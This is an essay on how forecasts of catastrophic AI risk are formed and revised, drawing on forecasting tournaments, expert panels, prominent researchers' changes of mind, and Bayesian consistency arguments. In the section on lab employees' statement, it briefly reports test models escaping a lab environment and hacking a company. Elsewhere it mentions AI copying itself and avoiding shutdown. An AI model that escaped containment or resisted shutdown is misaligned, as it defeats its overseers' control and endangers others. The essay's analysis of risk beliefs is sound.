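Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that disagreement shrinks when people consider longer periods and a wider range of harms. It does shrink in these answers, but partly because very different disasters are counted together. The sceptics' median chance that AI would intentionally cause human extinction by 2100 was 0.02%, while the other group's was 12%. The sceptics gave a higher chance than the other group, 4% against 2%, that people's misuse of AI would cause a large drop in well-being by 2100. Two people can therefore give similar chances that AI will cause some disaster in the next thousand years and still differ by a factor of hundreds on the chance that it will intentionally kill everyone by 2100.

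The remaining disagreement about extinction before 2100 had a lot to do with how people set up the problem. One concerned participant, Teshi, noticed that sceptics list what would have to go wrong for humanity to die out, while the concerned list what would have to go right for it to survive. Suppose extinction needs five things to go wrong, each with a 25% chance given the ones before. Its probability is

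0.25⁵ ≈ 0.1%

Now suppose survival needs four things to go right, each with a 93% chance given the ones before. The probability of extinction is then

1 − 0.93⁴ ≈ 25%

All the inputs look reasonable, and the results are close to the two groups' starting medians. But a list of things that must go wrong for extinction to happen makes it look too unlikely if other routes to extinction skip a step, and a list of things that must go right for people to survive makes extinction look too likely if they can recover from a failure. It would have been interesting to have the sceptics estimate the steps to survival and the concerned group estimate the steps to extinction.

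### Why so few people moved

Critics of the tournament blamed weak engagement, but the follow-up makes that explanation less convincing. Participants were paid for their time, had moderators and access to specialists, and could state the other side's case. For example, both groups listed the difficulty of killing everyone among the best arguments for low risk, and the difficulty of aligning AI among the best arguments for high risk. Rosenberg and colleagues call this "moderate" evidence against weak engagement in the body of their report and "strong" evidence in its conclusion. "Moderate" seems right, because the researchers judged the summaries themselves, and a person can repeat an argument accurately without grasping why others find it convincing. Some participants also still complained that the other side misunderstood them. A stricter test would have been to mix up the summaries and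 ask participants to identify those written by their own side.

Lack of time is harder to rule out as an explanation. Eighty hours is only two weeks of full-time work, and some of the concerned participants worked on AI safety for a living. But the sceptics had already spent up to four months on the tournament, so any further change from argument alone would have to be slow.

The way the organisers chose participants probably made movement less likely. They picked sceptics who were still below 1% after the tournament, which excluded anyone the tournament had already persuaded to go higher. They also looked for concerned people who could present the worried view clearly, and such people have usually heard the objections. Petty and Cacioppo's theory predicts that views formed through careful thought will resist further argument, which fits the difference between newcomers and self-described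 experts in the Harvard audience. The small movement among these 22 people is therefore a poor guide to how the same two months would affect AI researchers who have hardly considered the question.

People with different starting assumptions would still disagree about the risk even if they agreed about all the evidence. The mathematician Robert Aumann proved that ideal reasoners can't continue to disagree if they start from the same probabilities, know each other's current estimates, and know that they all know them. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* notes that the assumption of identical starting probabilities is doubtful in practice. Without that assumption, sharing evidence needn't narrow a disagreement at all. Suppose a sceptic at 0.1% and a concerned person at 25% both accept that a new finding is three times as probable if catastrophe is coming as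 if it isn't. The sceptic goes to 0.3% and the concerned person to 50%, which doubles the gap between them in percentage points. To get from 0.1% to 25%, the sceptic would need evidence that is about 330 times as probable if catastrophe is coming.

A low starting estimate also limits how much a sceptic can expect to change. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently think there is more than a 10% chance of moving to 1% or higher, because a 10% chance of reaching 1% already accounts for the whole 0.1%. So a search for events that sceptics expect would change their minds was bound to find small effects.

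The two groups started from different ideas of what normally happens. Sceptics pointed out that the world usually changes slowly and that humanity has survived for hundreds of thousands of years. The concerned pointed out that many large mammals died out when humans spread across the continents. Both accepted that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but the sceptics applied this to the claim that AI would kill everyone, and the concerned applied it to the claim that humanity would live on safely beside something much smarter.

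Distrust of long arguments also played a part. Gus, a sceptic, said thought experiments deserved "a high degree of skepticism", and Blake said that "whenever theory hits reality, reality usually overwhelms theory". People with this outlook can understand every step of the case for AI risk and still give the conclusion little weight. But distrust of theory can't be the whole explanation, because even real tests showing that AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown would raise the median sceptic's estimate of the risk only to 1%. Many sceptics also doubted that AI would want to kill people, or that it could reach all of them.

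The two sides mostly exchanged arguments, with little new evidence. In many adversarial collaborations, by contrast, opponents run a study together and have to face its results. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had taken part in such projects. About 34% said that they or their opponents had shifted their beliefs, 24% said neither had, and 41% said it was complicated. If even shared experiments often leave beliefs unchanged, there is little reason to expect two months of discussion about the year 2100 to change them much more often.

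### Asking experts every month

Forecasts from a single project also go out of date. In June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute, which had run both the tournament and the follow-up, began monthly surveys. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts, including highly cited AI scientists, economists, technical staff at AI companies and policy specialists. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions. In the first three surveys, experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey and explained their forecasts in an average of 92 words.

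That is more thought than people give most opinion polls, but far less than participants gave the adversarial collaboration. A survey also covers several subjects, so respondents may spend only a few minutes on a forecast of catastrophe.

The ninth survey ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026 and covered major risks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the median expert's forecast of a catastrophe, caused directly by AI, that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The experts answered for a slow scenario, in which AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, and a rapid one, in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

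| Catastrophe caused by AI | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| By 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| By 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The two columns cover only the slow and rapid scenarios. In an earlier survey, the average expert had given the slow one a 28% chance and the rapid one 23%, which leaves 49% for a scenario in between. If the risk by 2100 in that middle scenario is between 2% and 10%, the experts' overall forecast would be about 4% to 8%. This estimate is rough because it combines averages with medians and uses scenario probabilities that were about a year old.

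AI experts in the tournament gave a 12% chance of a catastrophe of the same size. The new panel includes many economists and policy specialists, and its members joined in a different way, so its lower estimate doesn't show that experts have become less worried since then.

Experts and superforecasters gave similar forecasts for a much smaller disaster. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage, and the median superforecaster gave 70%. Members of the public gave 35%, which is strangely low beside the Yahoo poll, in which 53% of Americans called it likely that AI would destroy humanity at some point. The samples and time limits differ, but few people who firmly expected the end of humanity would think an accident with 50 deaths unlikely. Perhaps people make an estimate when asked a precise question about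 a limited event, but express a feeling when the question is dramatic.

Unlike separate polls, repeated surveys of the same people can show whether a rise in the median from 5% to 8% came from many people moving a little or a few moving a lot. Researchers can also read what those people wrote before and after, and measure how much each expert's answers vary when little has happened. Across the early forecasts that let people express uncertainty, about half of the total variation came from disagreement between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty, so a small change in someone's answer may mean very little.

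Repeated surveys alone can't show why someone's forecast changed. Between two surveys, panel members read the news, talk to colleagues and use new AI models. Regular forecasting may also make them pay more attention to AI, and after a year they may no longer resemble the experts they were chosen to represent. The Forecasting Research Institute could measure this by recruiting new experts in the same way each year and comparing their first answers with long-standing members' current answers. If the two groups gave similar forecasts, the monthly questions themselves probably had little effect over the year.

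## How events and new evidence change minds

Two months of debate only slightly changed the views of most of the 22 sceptics and concerned participants. Some well-known people have changed their minds about advanced AI much faster and have publicly explained why. They differ in how much they already knew, and in whether a new argument or a new observation persuaded them.

### Geoffrey Hinton in 2023

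Geoffrey Hinton began working on neural networks in 1972 and shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, for that work. According to the New Statesman, he believed for a long time that machine intelligence could not surpass biological intelligence. He also assumed that superintelligence was so far off that "we could worry about it later", as he recalled in the Nobel Prize's *Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton*. Alan Turing had already predicted in 1951 that machines would eventually take control.

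At Google, Hinton tried to design language models for analog hardware, which would use much less power. In an interview quoted on the notes page *Geoffrey Hinton*, he says this work made him "fully realize the advantage of being digital". Thousands of computers can run identical copies of a digital model, and the copies can share what each one learns. People can't copy knowledge this way, and Hinton called teaching someone quantum mechanics "a long, painful process" in a talk that Brown describes in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*. The idea that digital intelligence might simply be better "got me really nervous" at the start of 2023, he recalled in a conversation transcribed by The Singju Post.

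Recent models had also impressed Hinton. He thought GPT-4 was starting to show common sense and that such models knew a thousand times as much as a person despite having far fewer connections than a brain. By May 2023 he had "suddenly switched" his views on whether machines would become more intelligent than people (quoted in Fortune, 2023).

A new argument seems to account for at least half of Hinton's change of mind. He realized what perfect copying implied for learning, though computers could copy files perfectly before he built his first neural network. The models' abilities also mattered, because a thousand copies sharing knowledge aren't frightening if none of them can learn much.

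Hinton changed his mind about one premise of the case for existential risk, but he was still far from certain of disaster. In the Nobel Prize interview, he said that people who are sure AI will take over are crazy, and so are people who are sure everything will be fine.

Some news reports oversimplified why Hinton left Google. Fortune described him as having resigned specifically to share his concerns, but in June 2024 he told interviewers from the University of Edinburgh that he had left "because I was old" and had used the opportunity to warn people. He concentrated on the existential threat because many people dismissed it as science fiction, while they already recognised the other dangers, so how often he talks about extinction is a poor guide to how likely he thinks it is.

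### Yoshua Bengio in 2023

Bengio had known the argument about losing control of AI for about four years without changing course, partly because human-level AI seemed far away. Existing systems were poor at deliberate reasoning, and he had argued in his papers that they lacked some of the ingredients for it.

ChatGPT weakened that belief and GPT-4 weakened it further. GPT-4 reasoned noticeably better, probably without any fundamental change beyond more computing power, longer training and more or better data. Bengio had also spent two years on a method that might close the remaining gap. He cut his estimate to between 5 and 20 years, with 90% confidence. According to Time, it took him all winter and much of the spring to adjust.

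In his case, the change came mostly from an observation that made an argument he already accepted seem urgent. Once he was concerned, he started reading more about AI safety, and then concluded that nobody yet knows how to make an AI agent controllable. A survey in late 2023 would have recorded him as worried and as having thought a lot about the subject, and readers might have assumed that the thinking came before the worry.

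Bengio also credits Hinton with explaining, in a talk in Cambridge in May 2023, why human-level AI would quickly become superhuman. Speech carries about 39 bits per second, while computers can exchange what they have learned many orders of magnitude faster. Hinton's and Bengio's changes of mind, two of the most famous, therefore rest partly on the same argument, and treating them as independent counts some evidence twice.

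Feelings may have influenced Bengio's views. He mentions that his 20-month-old grandchild was often in his thoughts, which is a good reason to care about a catastrophe but isn't evidence that one is more likely. However, he set out the arguments in his *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* partly because he "would really like to be convinced that we need not worry". Wishful thinking is therefore unlikely to explain his alarm, though he accepts that biases probably still affect his reasoning.

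### Dwarkesh Patel in 2026

Dwarkesh Patel interviews leading AI researchers on a podcast, so he had heard the case for rapid progress many times. In July 2025 he put the chance of AGI by 2040 at 60%, according to the Limitless Podcast. He had argued for a year and a half that models lack basic learning abilities and are less productive as a result. Early in 2026 he would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away.

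In November, Patel (2026) predicted in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. One of the main reasons was AI's progress in mathematics. In 2023, models could not reliably add four-digit numbers. In 2025, they could win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and in autumn 2026 an OpenAI model solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems that each carry a million-dollar prize, in 88 hours.

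Two years earlier, Patel had publicly asked Anthropic's Dario Amodei why models with such wide knowledge didn't connect ideas from different fields and make discoveries. That question was in effect a crux for Patel. His account of changing his mind is easier to trust because he had named the missing evidence well before the answer changed.

The mathematics alone doesn't settle how soon AI will automate AI research, so Patel also needed an argument. The philosopher Toby Ord had pointed out that there is "very little evidence" that current AI can ask powerful questions or find profound new fields of mathematics. Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without these abilities, and that AI companies need them less than mathematicians do, because mathematicians want to understand why something is true, while a company only needs a training recipe that works. As direct evidence,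 he cites METR's conclusion that Anthropic's progress on well-scoped tasks was twice as fast as a year before, and that the company's use of AI probably caused most of the acceleration.

A reader who used AI at work every day objected that he saw nothing of the kind. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) still thinks it is wrong to conclude that GPT-6 can do all office work. He seems to have kept much of his old view of ordinary jobs but changed his mind about AI research, where tasks are easier to check.

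This is a change of mind about timing, which need not alter a person's p(doom). AI researchers' timelines shortened by 13 years between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, while their median risk estimates stayed the same. Something similar may be true of Paul Christiano, who has worked on AI safety for about a decade. In 2023 he gave a 46% chance that humanity would irreversibly mess up its future within ten years of building powerful AI. In November 2026 he gave a 50% chance of disaster if development continues as fast as possible (Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*). The definitions differ, but the figures are close. More strikingly, he now sees "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*).

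### People who stayed sceptical

The philosopher David Thorstad reviewed Joe Carlsmith's long report on AI risk and put the chance of catastrophe at 0.00002%, or one in five million. He later called even this "too generous" and said he was "not convinced" that "estimating AI risk makes good methodological sense", according to Carlsmith's *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023).

Events can hardly affect the objection that nobody can sensibly estimate the chance of human extinction. A model solving a famous mathematics problem, for example, gives no information about whether such an estimate is possible. But the objection is an odd reason to give a tiny number, because if nobody can estimate the risk, one in five million is no better supported than 5%, unless extraordinary claims should start with a probability near zero, as the sceptics in the adversarial collaboration thought.

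Ege Erdil, a researcher who has spent years forecasting AI, had seen the same results in mathematics as Patel. In late November 2026 he still gave only about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, and his median date for full automation was 2040. Daniel Kokotajlo, who debated him, put the chance of the explosion at more than 50%. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) reports that the two agreed more than Patel had expected, and that both thought society needed a plan at either probability.

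### Why published changes of mind are a biased sample

Suppose an impressive new model comes out, and 100 researchers become much more worried while 100 become much less worried. Those who now think humanity is in danger have a strong reason to tell everyone, so say 20 of them give interviews or write essays. Those who have stopped worrying can return to their work, so say only two of them speak publicly. The public then hears from ten alarmed researchers for every reassured one, even though equal numbers changed their minds in each direction.

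Journalists add to the bias, because a pioneer who comes to regret his life's work makes a better story than one whose views haven't changed. A fairer sample would be people chosen before anyone knew their conclusions, such as the three winners of the 2018 Turing Award. Two of them, Hinton and Bengio, became alarmed, while Yann LeCun still puts the risk near zero. That is a notable share, but three people are too few to represent the field. Large surveys represent it better, and they found the same median p(doom) before and after the months in which Hinton and Bengio changed their minds.

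People may also be wrong about what changed their minds. Hinton has mentioned both his analog research and GPT-4's abilities as reasons for changing his mind, but he can't test which mattered more. Forecasts with written reasons, collected before and after an event, would be more reliable evidence than memories.

### Repeated surprise at the labs

On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Stan (2026) reports in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* that the signatories wanted the option of slowing down later and did not ask for a pause at the time. The statement's page, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), later listed 1,171 names.

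The signatories publicly accepted "a real risk" that AI will advance beyond anyone's ability to understand or control it. Their signatures are much weaker evidence of their p(doom). Someone with a p(doom) of 1% could sign as a precaution, and someone at 90% could refuse because the request was too weak. Bengio recalls a similar case from 1939, when the physicist Enrico Fermi thought a nuclear chain reaction had about a 10% chance of working. Fermi thought the conservative response was to play the possibility down, while his colleague Leo Szilard thought it was to assume that the reaction would work and take every precaution.

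Signing also required little sacrifice, since Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the statement, and nobody had to resign, as Jacob Coxon later did. We also can't tell from the number of signatures what share of employees agree, because Google and Meta alone employ more than 200,000 people, most of whom don't develop AI models. The timing may have helped attract signatures. A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that two test models had escaped a lab environment, reached the open internet and hacked another company, according to ABC7's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026).

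Seventy-six signatories added personal comments. Stephanie Chan of Google, who has worked in AI for a decade, wrote of being "surprised again and again at how rapidly the technology advances", despite repeatedly updating predictions. Matthew Rahtz, also of Google, had evaluated AI capabilities for three years and still found the recent pace "a shock".

Occasional surprise is normal, but well-calibrated forecasters should be surprised by slow progress about as often as by fast progress. Suppose someone names a date by which they think a model is equally likely or unlikely to pass some test, and revises their expectations after each result. The chance that progress beats their date eight times in a row is

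0.5⁸ = 1/256 ≈ 0.4%

People who remember being repeatedly surprised by how fast AI advanced have probably been expecting progress to be too slow, unless they have forgotten the times when it disappointed them. Written forecasts suggest that people do underestimate the pace. AI won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad at least five years earlier than the median expert and the median superforecaster in the 2022 forecasting tournament had expected.

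### Predictable updating

People who expect to be surprised again can correct for it in advance. Carlsmith noticed that many people become much more worried about existential risk from AI each time they try a better model, and he argues that people who can foresee this reaction should already be more concerned.

The argument rests on the rule that tied together the imaginary forecaster Alice's estimates in the adversarial collaboration. In general form it is

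P(H) = Σ P(e) P(H | e)

Here H is the hypothesis, such as an existential catastrophe from AI, each e is a possible piece of evidence, and P(H | e) is the probability of H after seeing e. Under this rule, a person's probability today must equal the average of the probabilities they might have later, weighted by how likely each one is.

Suppose Maya has a p(doom) of 5%. She thinks there is an even chance that next year's best model will run a research project from start to finish, and that if it does, her p(doom) will rise to 20%. If x is her p(doom) in the case where it doesn't, then

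0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × x = 5%

which makes x equal to −10%. No probability can be negative, so Maya's beliefs contradict one another. If her p(doom) today were 12%, x would be 4%, and her beliefs would fit together. She could instead keep her 5% and decide that the model is less likely to succeed, or that its success would worry her less. If she keeps both the 5% and the 20%, the chance of success can be at most 25%, and even then a failure would have to take her p(doom) to zero.

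Carlsmith made a mistake of this kind. In a 2021 report he put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2070 at 5%, and the chance that people would build the relevant kind of advanced AI by then at 65%. Together these imply about an 8% chance of catastrophe (5/65) if people did build it. When he imagined facing machines that outperformed people in science, strategy and persuasion, he expected to be far more frightened than an 8% chance would warrant. He soon more than doubled his estimate. He says new evidence may have justified the increase, but thinks the first figure may have been wrong to begin with.

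To show why such inconsistency matters, Carlsmith imagines a bet about GPT-6, which was years away when he wrote. A person expects her p(doom) to be 20% if GPT-6 turns out to be "scary smart". She agrees to sell a ticket in that case for $30. The ticket pays $100 if doom comes, assuming the money could be collected. She expects the ticket to be worth $20, so this looks like a good deal. Then GPT-6 arrives, it frightens her, and her p(doom) jumps to 50%. She now has to accept $30 for a ticket she values at $50.

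The rule doesn't forbid people from predicting which way they will move. In another of Carlsmith's examples, someone gives GPT-6 an 80% chance of being scary smart, and has a p(doom) of 50% if it is and 10% if it isn't. Their p(doom) today should be

0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%

They will probably become more worried, but a likely rise of 8 points balances an unlikely fall of 32.

Even a sceptic can reasonably expect to worry more for a while. In an example that Katja Grace suggested to Carlsmith, you are in a boat and think there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead. One waterfall in ten is big enough to kill you, so your chance of dying is 8%. If there is no waterfall, you will see a sign saying so one mile down the river. You will probably pass that point without seeing a sign, and your estimate will then rise to 10%. Someone who thinks AGI is likely but probably safe is in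 a similar position. Their worry should grow as AGI gets closer, but a jump from 8% to 50% would need further explanation.

Years without a catastrophe are also evidence, though often weak evidence. In *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument*, Scott Alexander compares two theories about the war in Ukraine, one in which each new type of weapon sent there has a 2% chance of provoking a Russian nuclear strike and one in which the chance is zero. Someone who considers them equally likely, then sees three new types sent without a strike, should still give the first theory a 48.5% chance. Similarly, if someone feared a 2% risk of catastrophe from each new AI model, three models without one should reassure them only slightly.

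### When the argument fails

The main exception is when the expected reaction would be a mistake. A man who is afraid of flying knows that once he boards, he will feel sure the plane is going to crash. He shouldn't raise his estimate of the risk today, because boarding will tell him nothing new about the plane. In the formula, P(H | e) is the probability that the evidence supports, which can differ from the one a frightened person would give.

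The argument therefore depends on whether people should trust their later reactions. Carlsmith mostly trusts his, since his future self will have seen more, but he calls this a judgement call. Distance can mislead people, as when young men going to war say the trenches will be terrible but only grasp what that means when they arrive. Closeness can mislead them too, since a chatbot with a charming human face could change people's feelings about AI without giving them any evidence about its goals.

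People can check whether they have changed their minds by the right amount by asking how much more likely the evidence was if a catastrophe is coming than if it isn't. For example, someone with a p(doom) of 5% might read that OpenAI's test models escaped and hacked a company. If they had thought such an incident was 90% likely by now given a coming catastrophe, and 60% likely otherwise, the likelihood ratio is 1.5 and their p(doom) should rise to about 7%. If it rises to 20% instead, either they are overreacting or they had underestimated how strong that evidence would be.

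Researchers could find out how common this is by asking people, before the next major model comes out, for their p(doom) and for what it would be if the model passed certain tests. If the model passed and people usually ended up with a higher p(doom) than they had predicted, that would show they had underestimated their reactions, but not whether those reactions were justified.

The rule also poorly describes people whose p(doom) rises and falls with their mood, as Carlsmith admits his does. One reader of the essay calculated that a consistent person should see less than a 0.5% chance of swinging from 20% to 30% and back ten times. Grace suggested that people can keep only part of their evidence in mind at once, much as in Zaller's model of survey answers. If so, the average of a person's answers over a month may represent their evidence better than their answer on any one day.

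Finally, the rule assumes that people have thought carefully about today's number. Carlsmith imagines someone who is pressed for the probability that the next US president will be a potato. They say one in 10⁵⁰, then change it to one in 10⁴⁰, and a critic accuses them of an absurdly large update. But the first figure was only a guess at how to write "practically impossible". Many people's 5% for existential risk from AI may be a similar guess, and someone who later finds 20% better supported should follow Carlsmith's advice to "just say oops" rather than hold back for the sake of consistency.

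## Whether more thought gives a more accurate view

Carlsmith came to doubt his 5% estimate partly because it didn't fit his other beliefs. More thought often exposes mistakes like that, but it also gives people time to argue themselves into new ones. Nobody can yet check whether a forecast of extinction from AI is right, so most of the evidence about whether more thought improves accuracy comes from other questions.

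### What extra thought can fix

The usual way to mark a forecast is the Brier score. On a yes-or-no question, it is the squared error in the probability of "yes" plus the squared error in the probability of "no". Someone who gives an event a 90% chance scores

(0.9 − 1)² + (0.1 − 0)² = 0.02

if it happens and 1.62 if it doesn't. The best possible score is 0, the worst is 2, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.5.

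Making inconsistent answers consistent can improve this score whatever happens. The researchers in Grace's survey gave a median of 10% for a catastrophe from loss of control of AI, but only 5% for an AI catastrophe from any cause, which includes loss of control. Suppose one person gave both answers, noticed the inconsistency and changed each to 7.5%. The table shows the total score for the two answers.

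| What happens | 10% and 5% | 7.5% and 7.5% |
|---|---|---|
| No AI catastrophe | 0.025 | 0.0225 |
| A catastrophe, but not from loss of control | 1.825 | 1.7225 |
| A catastrophe from loss of control | 3.425 | 3.4225 |

The new answers score better in all three cases, although the person has learned nothing about AI. But the gain is tiny in two of them, and a consistent person can still be badly wrong. In the adversarial collaboration, a sceptic who put the risk at 0.1% and a concerned participant who put it at 25% could both have been perfectly consistent.

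Extra thought can also bring in something that a quick answer left out. Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015), in *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, give the example of forecasting whether the UN General Assembly would recognise a Palestinian state by the end of September 2011. Someone who had read that most members were in favour might have expected it to, but someone who knew the institution better would have realised that a few powerful countries could delay a vote. Similarly, one concerned participant in the adversarial collaboration lowered an estimate after remembering that governments might regulate AI. Unlike that participant, people who forecast the UN vote soon found out whether the extra consideration had helped.

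### Practice on questions with answers

The UN question came from a tournament that a research agency of the US intelligence services sponsored from 2011 to 2013. Mellers, Ungar and colleagues used the tournament as an experiment, randomly assigning people to work alone or in teams, with or without training (*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, 2014). The most effective training took about 45 minutes and taught people to start from how often similar events had happened, average several estimates, and watch for errors such as overconfidence.

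These are the average Brier scores from the second year, for forecasts that people made in the middle two weeks of a question's life:

| | No training | Training |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| In a team | 0.32 | 0.28 |

On yes-or-no questions, a person would score 0.39 by always putting about 56% on the correct answer, and 0.28 by always putting about 63% on it. The combined effect of training and teamwork was therefore equivalent to putting roughly seven more percentage points on the correct answer, a modest but real gain for less than an hour of teaching and some discussion. Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016) found in *Developing expert political judgment* that similar training improved scores by 6 to 11% in a four-year series of tournaments.

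In the first year, another group worked alone but could see the spread of other people's forecasts. They were more accurate than people who couldn't see those forecasts, and less accurate than people in teams. Deferring to a crowd therefore seems to improve accuracy, and exchanging articles and arguments seems to improve it more, although the teams had also learned to criticise one another constructively.

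The effect of time alone is less clear. Mellers and colleagues found that people who spent longer on a question and revised their forecasts more often were more accurate. But these habits were not assigned at random, so it may be that motivated, able people both take longer and forecast better.

Forecasters in the tournament had two advantages that people thinking about existential risk from AI lack. Questions stayed open for about three and a half months on average, and forecasters saw new scores whenever one closed, so they could learn from their mistakes. They could also usually find similar past events to start from, whereas people disagree about which past events are similar to extinction from AI.

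### When believers write the arguments

Selection can affect arguments as well as people. In a sceptical 2023 essay, the forecaster Nuño Sempere argued that a small, intelligent community had spent years producing arguments that AI is dangerous, while no community had put the same effort into arguments that it isn't. This can happen without dishonesty. Someone who finds the case for concern absurd will usually move on to something else and never develop their objections. One of Sempere's fellow forecasters compared the situation to that of Christian apologists, who can answer every common objection and sincerely feel that they are winning the debate.

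To see how much this could matter, suppose there are 20 equally good arguments on each side, and that each one should multiply or divide a reader's odds by 1.2. Believers have found 16 of theirs and sceptics only four. A reader who starts at 5% and weighs every available argument correctly will multiply her odds by

1.2¹² ≈ 8.9

and end at 32%. If she could see all 40 arguments, she would still be at 5%.

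Sempere also suggests why conversations like Gates's might work so well. He says people worried about AI have told him that each newcomer has different reasons for rejecting the argument, and that discussing those reasons one to one can persuade anyone. In each conversation, a newcomer with one or two objections faces someone who has heard them many times. Newcomers could therefore lose every conversation even if their combined objections made a strong case.

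A commenter who thinks the risk is very high replied that the debate is too old for this to matter much. People have already found most of the important arguments, so ten times as much effort on one side no longer produces ten times as many good ones. In the example, if believers had found 19 of their arguments and sceptics 16, the reader would end at only 8%. This is a fair point, but it holds only if the best objections are easy to find. The commenter conceded that the search for objections had been shallower and had mostly produced what people need to win a casual argument or write an editorial.

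Selection may also favour reassuring views in some places. Far more people build AI than study its dangers, and the builders have reasons to argue that their work is safe.

Sempere's objection is a reason to give the arguments for concern less weight, but not to ignore them. He estimated the risk at about 10% and thought estimates of 70 or 80% within our lifetimes were probably wrong. Another commenter found the case for high risk fairly persuasive but lowered the resulting estimate to about 5% to allow for problems like these, though the size of such a discount is largely a guess.

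### Groups that move further in the same direction

People who discuss a question with others who already agree with them tend to end up with a more extreme version of their original view. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls this "the law of group polarization". In *What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (2007), David Schkade, Sunstein and Reid Hastie had small groups in two Colorado cities, liberal Boulder and conservative Colorado Springs, discuss climate change, affirmative action and same-sex civil unions. The Boulder groups became more liberal and the Colorado Springs groups more conservative. Members of the same group also disagreed less with one another afterwards, even when they answered anonymously.

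Part of the explanation is social, since people like to be further than average in the direction their group favors. The rest comes from the arguments people share. Suppose six people start at 5%, and each then hears three arguments for concern about AI and one against. All the arguments are different, and each is as strong as those in the last example. Alone, each person should move to 7%. If they share everything they've heard, they will have 18 arguments for concern and six against, and should all move to 32%.

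This can be good reasoning. If the arguments reached them by chance, the group has more evidence than any member had, and 32% is the better estimate. But the estimate is skewed if they met because they had all heard mostly worrying arguments, since the meeting then leaves out people who heard the opposite mix. Six such people would bring everyone back to 5%.

Sempere suspects something like this in the San Francisco Bay Area, where people who move there often become more worried about AI. He points out that people separated from their normal lives are easier to persuade of unusual ideas, whether true or false. The commenter who thinks the risk is very high had the opposite experience. That commenter had found the idea of AI overthrowing humanity too weird to take seriously, and spending time with people who discussed it calmly made it possible to weigh the arguments on both sides. Both accounts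 are plausible, and either could explain why someone's p(doom) rises after moving to San Francisco.

The forecasting teams are the best evidence against the general worry, because discussion made them more accurate. But Mellers and colleagues assigned people to the teams at random, taught them to demand good evidence and published the teams' scores. A group of friends who all joined the same movement has none of these protections. Including opponents may also help, since the concerned side of the adversarial collaboration did not become more extreme.

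### Numerate people can disagree more

*The polarizing impact of science literacy and numeracy* (Kahan, Peters and colleagues, 2012) gives a reason to doubt that being good at handling evidence protects people from these traps. The researchers asked a representative sample of 1,540 American adults to rate the risk from climate change from 0 to 10. The same people took a science quiz, solved 14 mathematical word problems, and answered questions about how society should work.

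People who favoured social hierarchy and individual self-reliance rated the risk of climate change at 3.15 on average, and people who favoured equality and collective responsibility rated it at 7.4. The most scientifically literate and numerate members of the sceptical group were slightly further from the other side than the rest of their group. We would expect the opposite if the group were sceptical only because it didn't understand the science. Higher scores on the quiz and the word problems went with a little more concern among egalitarians (a correlation of 0.08) and a little less among the hierarchical group (−0.12). Higher scores also went with a wider gap between the groups on nuclear power.

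Kahan and colleagues suggest that people gain more from agreeing with their friends than from being right about the climate, which one person's opinion can't affect. On this account, people who reason well are better at finding evidence for their group's position and explaining away evidence against it.

The pattern itself has held up fairly well. *Tracking Public Beliefs About Anthropogenic Climate Change* reports a similar pattern across many surveys, using education instead of numeracy and political party instead of worldview. Agreement with climate scientists rises with education among Democrats and independents, but stays level or falls among Republicans. *The polarizing impact of numeracy, economic literacy, and science literacy* finds that more knowledgeable people were also more divided about immigration, but notes that something other than biased reasoning could explain this.

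The explanation has held up less well. Its main experimental support comes from a different design, in which people read a table of figures and work out which conclusion the figures support. *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning* (Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand, 2023) used this design on five contentious issues with a large representative sample of Americans. People did better when the correct answer suited their politics, so they were biased. But numerate people did better than others whether or not the answer suited them, which is the opposite of what the theory predicts. *Motivated reasoning about climate change* also found no significant sign that numeracy made people favour their own side more, although its result was inconclusive.

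Even if the explanation were right, the survey would be weak evidence against thinking about AI. The correlations are tiny and account for about 1% of the variation in each group's answers. Kahan and colleagues measured ability, not how long people had thought about climate change. A widening gap also doesn't mean that everyone is getting less accurate, since the egalitarians with the highest scores were closer to the scientists' view. The finding would become more relevant to AI if a high or low p(doom) became a sign of membership in a political party or profession, as it may already be in some workplaces.

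### Arguments that sound right

In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2013), Scott Alexander describes a friend in business who complained that job applicants lacked the basic skill of believing arguments. They would follow an argument, find nothing wrong with it and still not accept its conclusion. Alexander thinks the applicants have a point. He recalls reading books that rewrote ancient history and finding them obviously correct, then reading the rebuttals and finding those obviously correct too. He concluded that on such subjects, his being convinced by an argument was no evidence that it was true.

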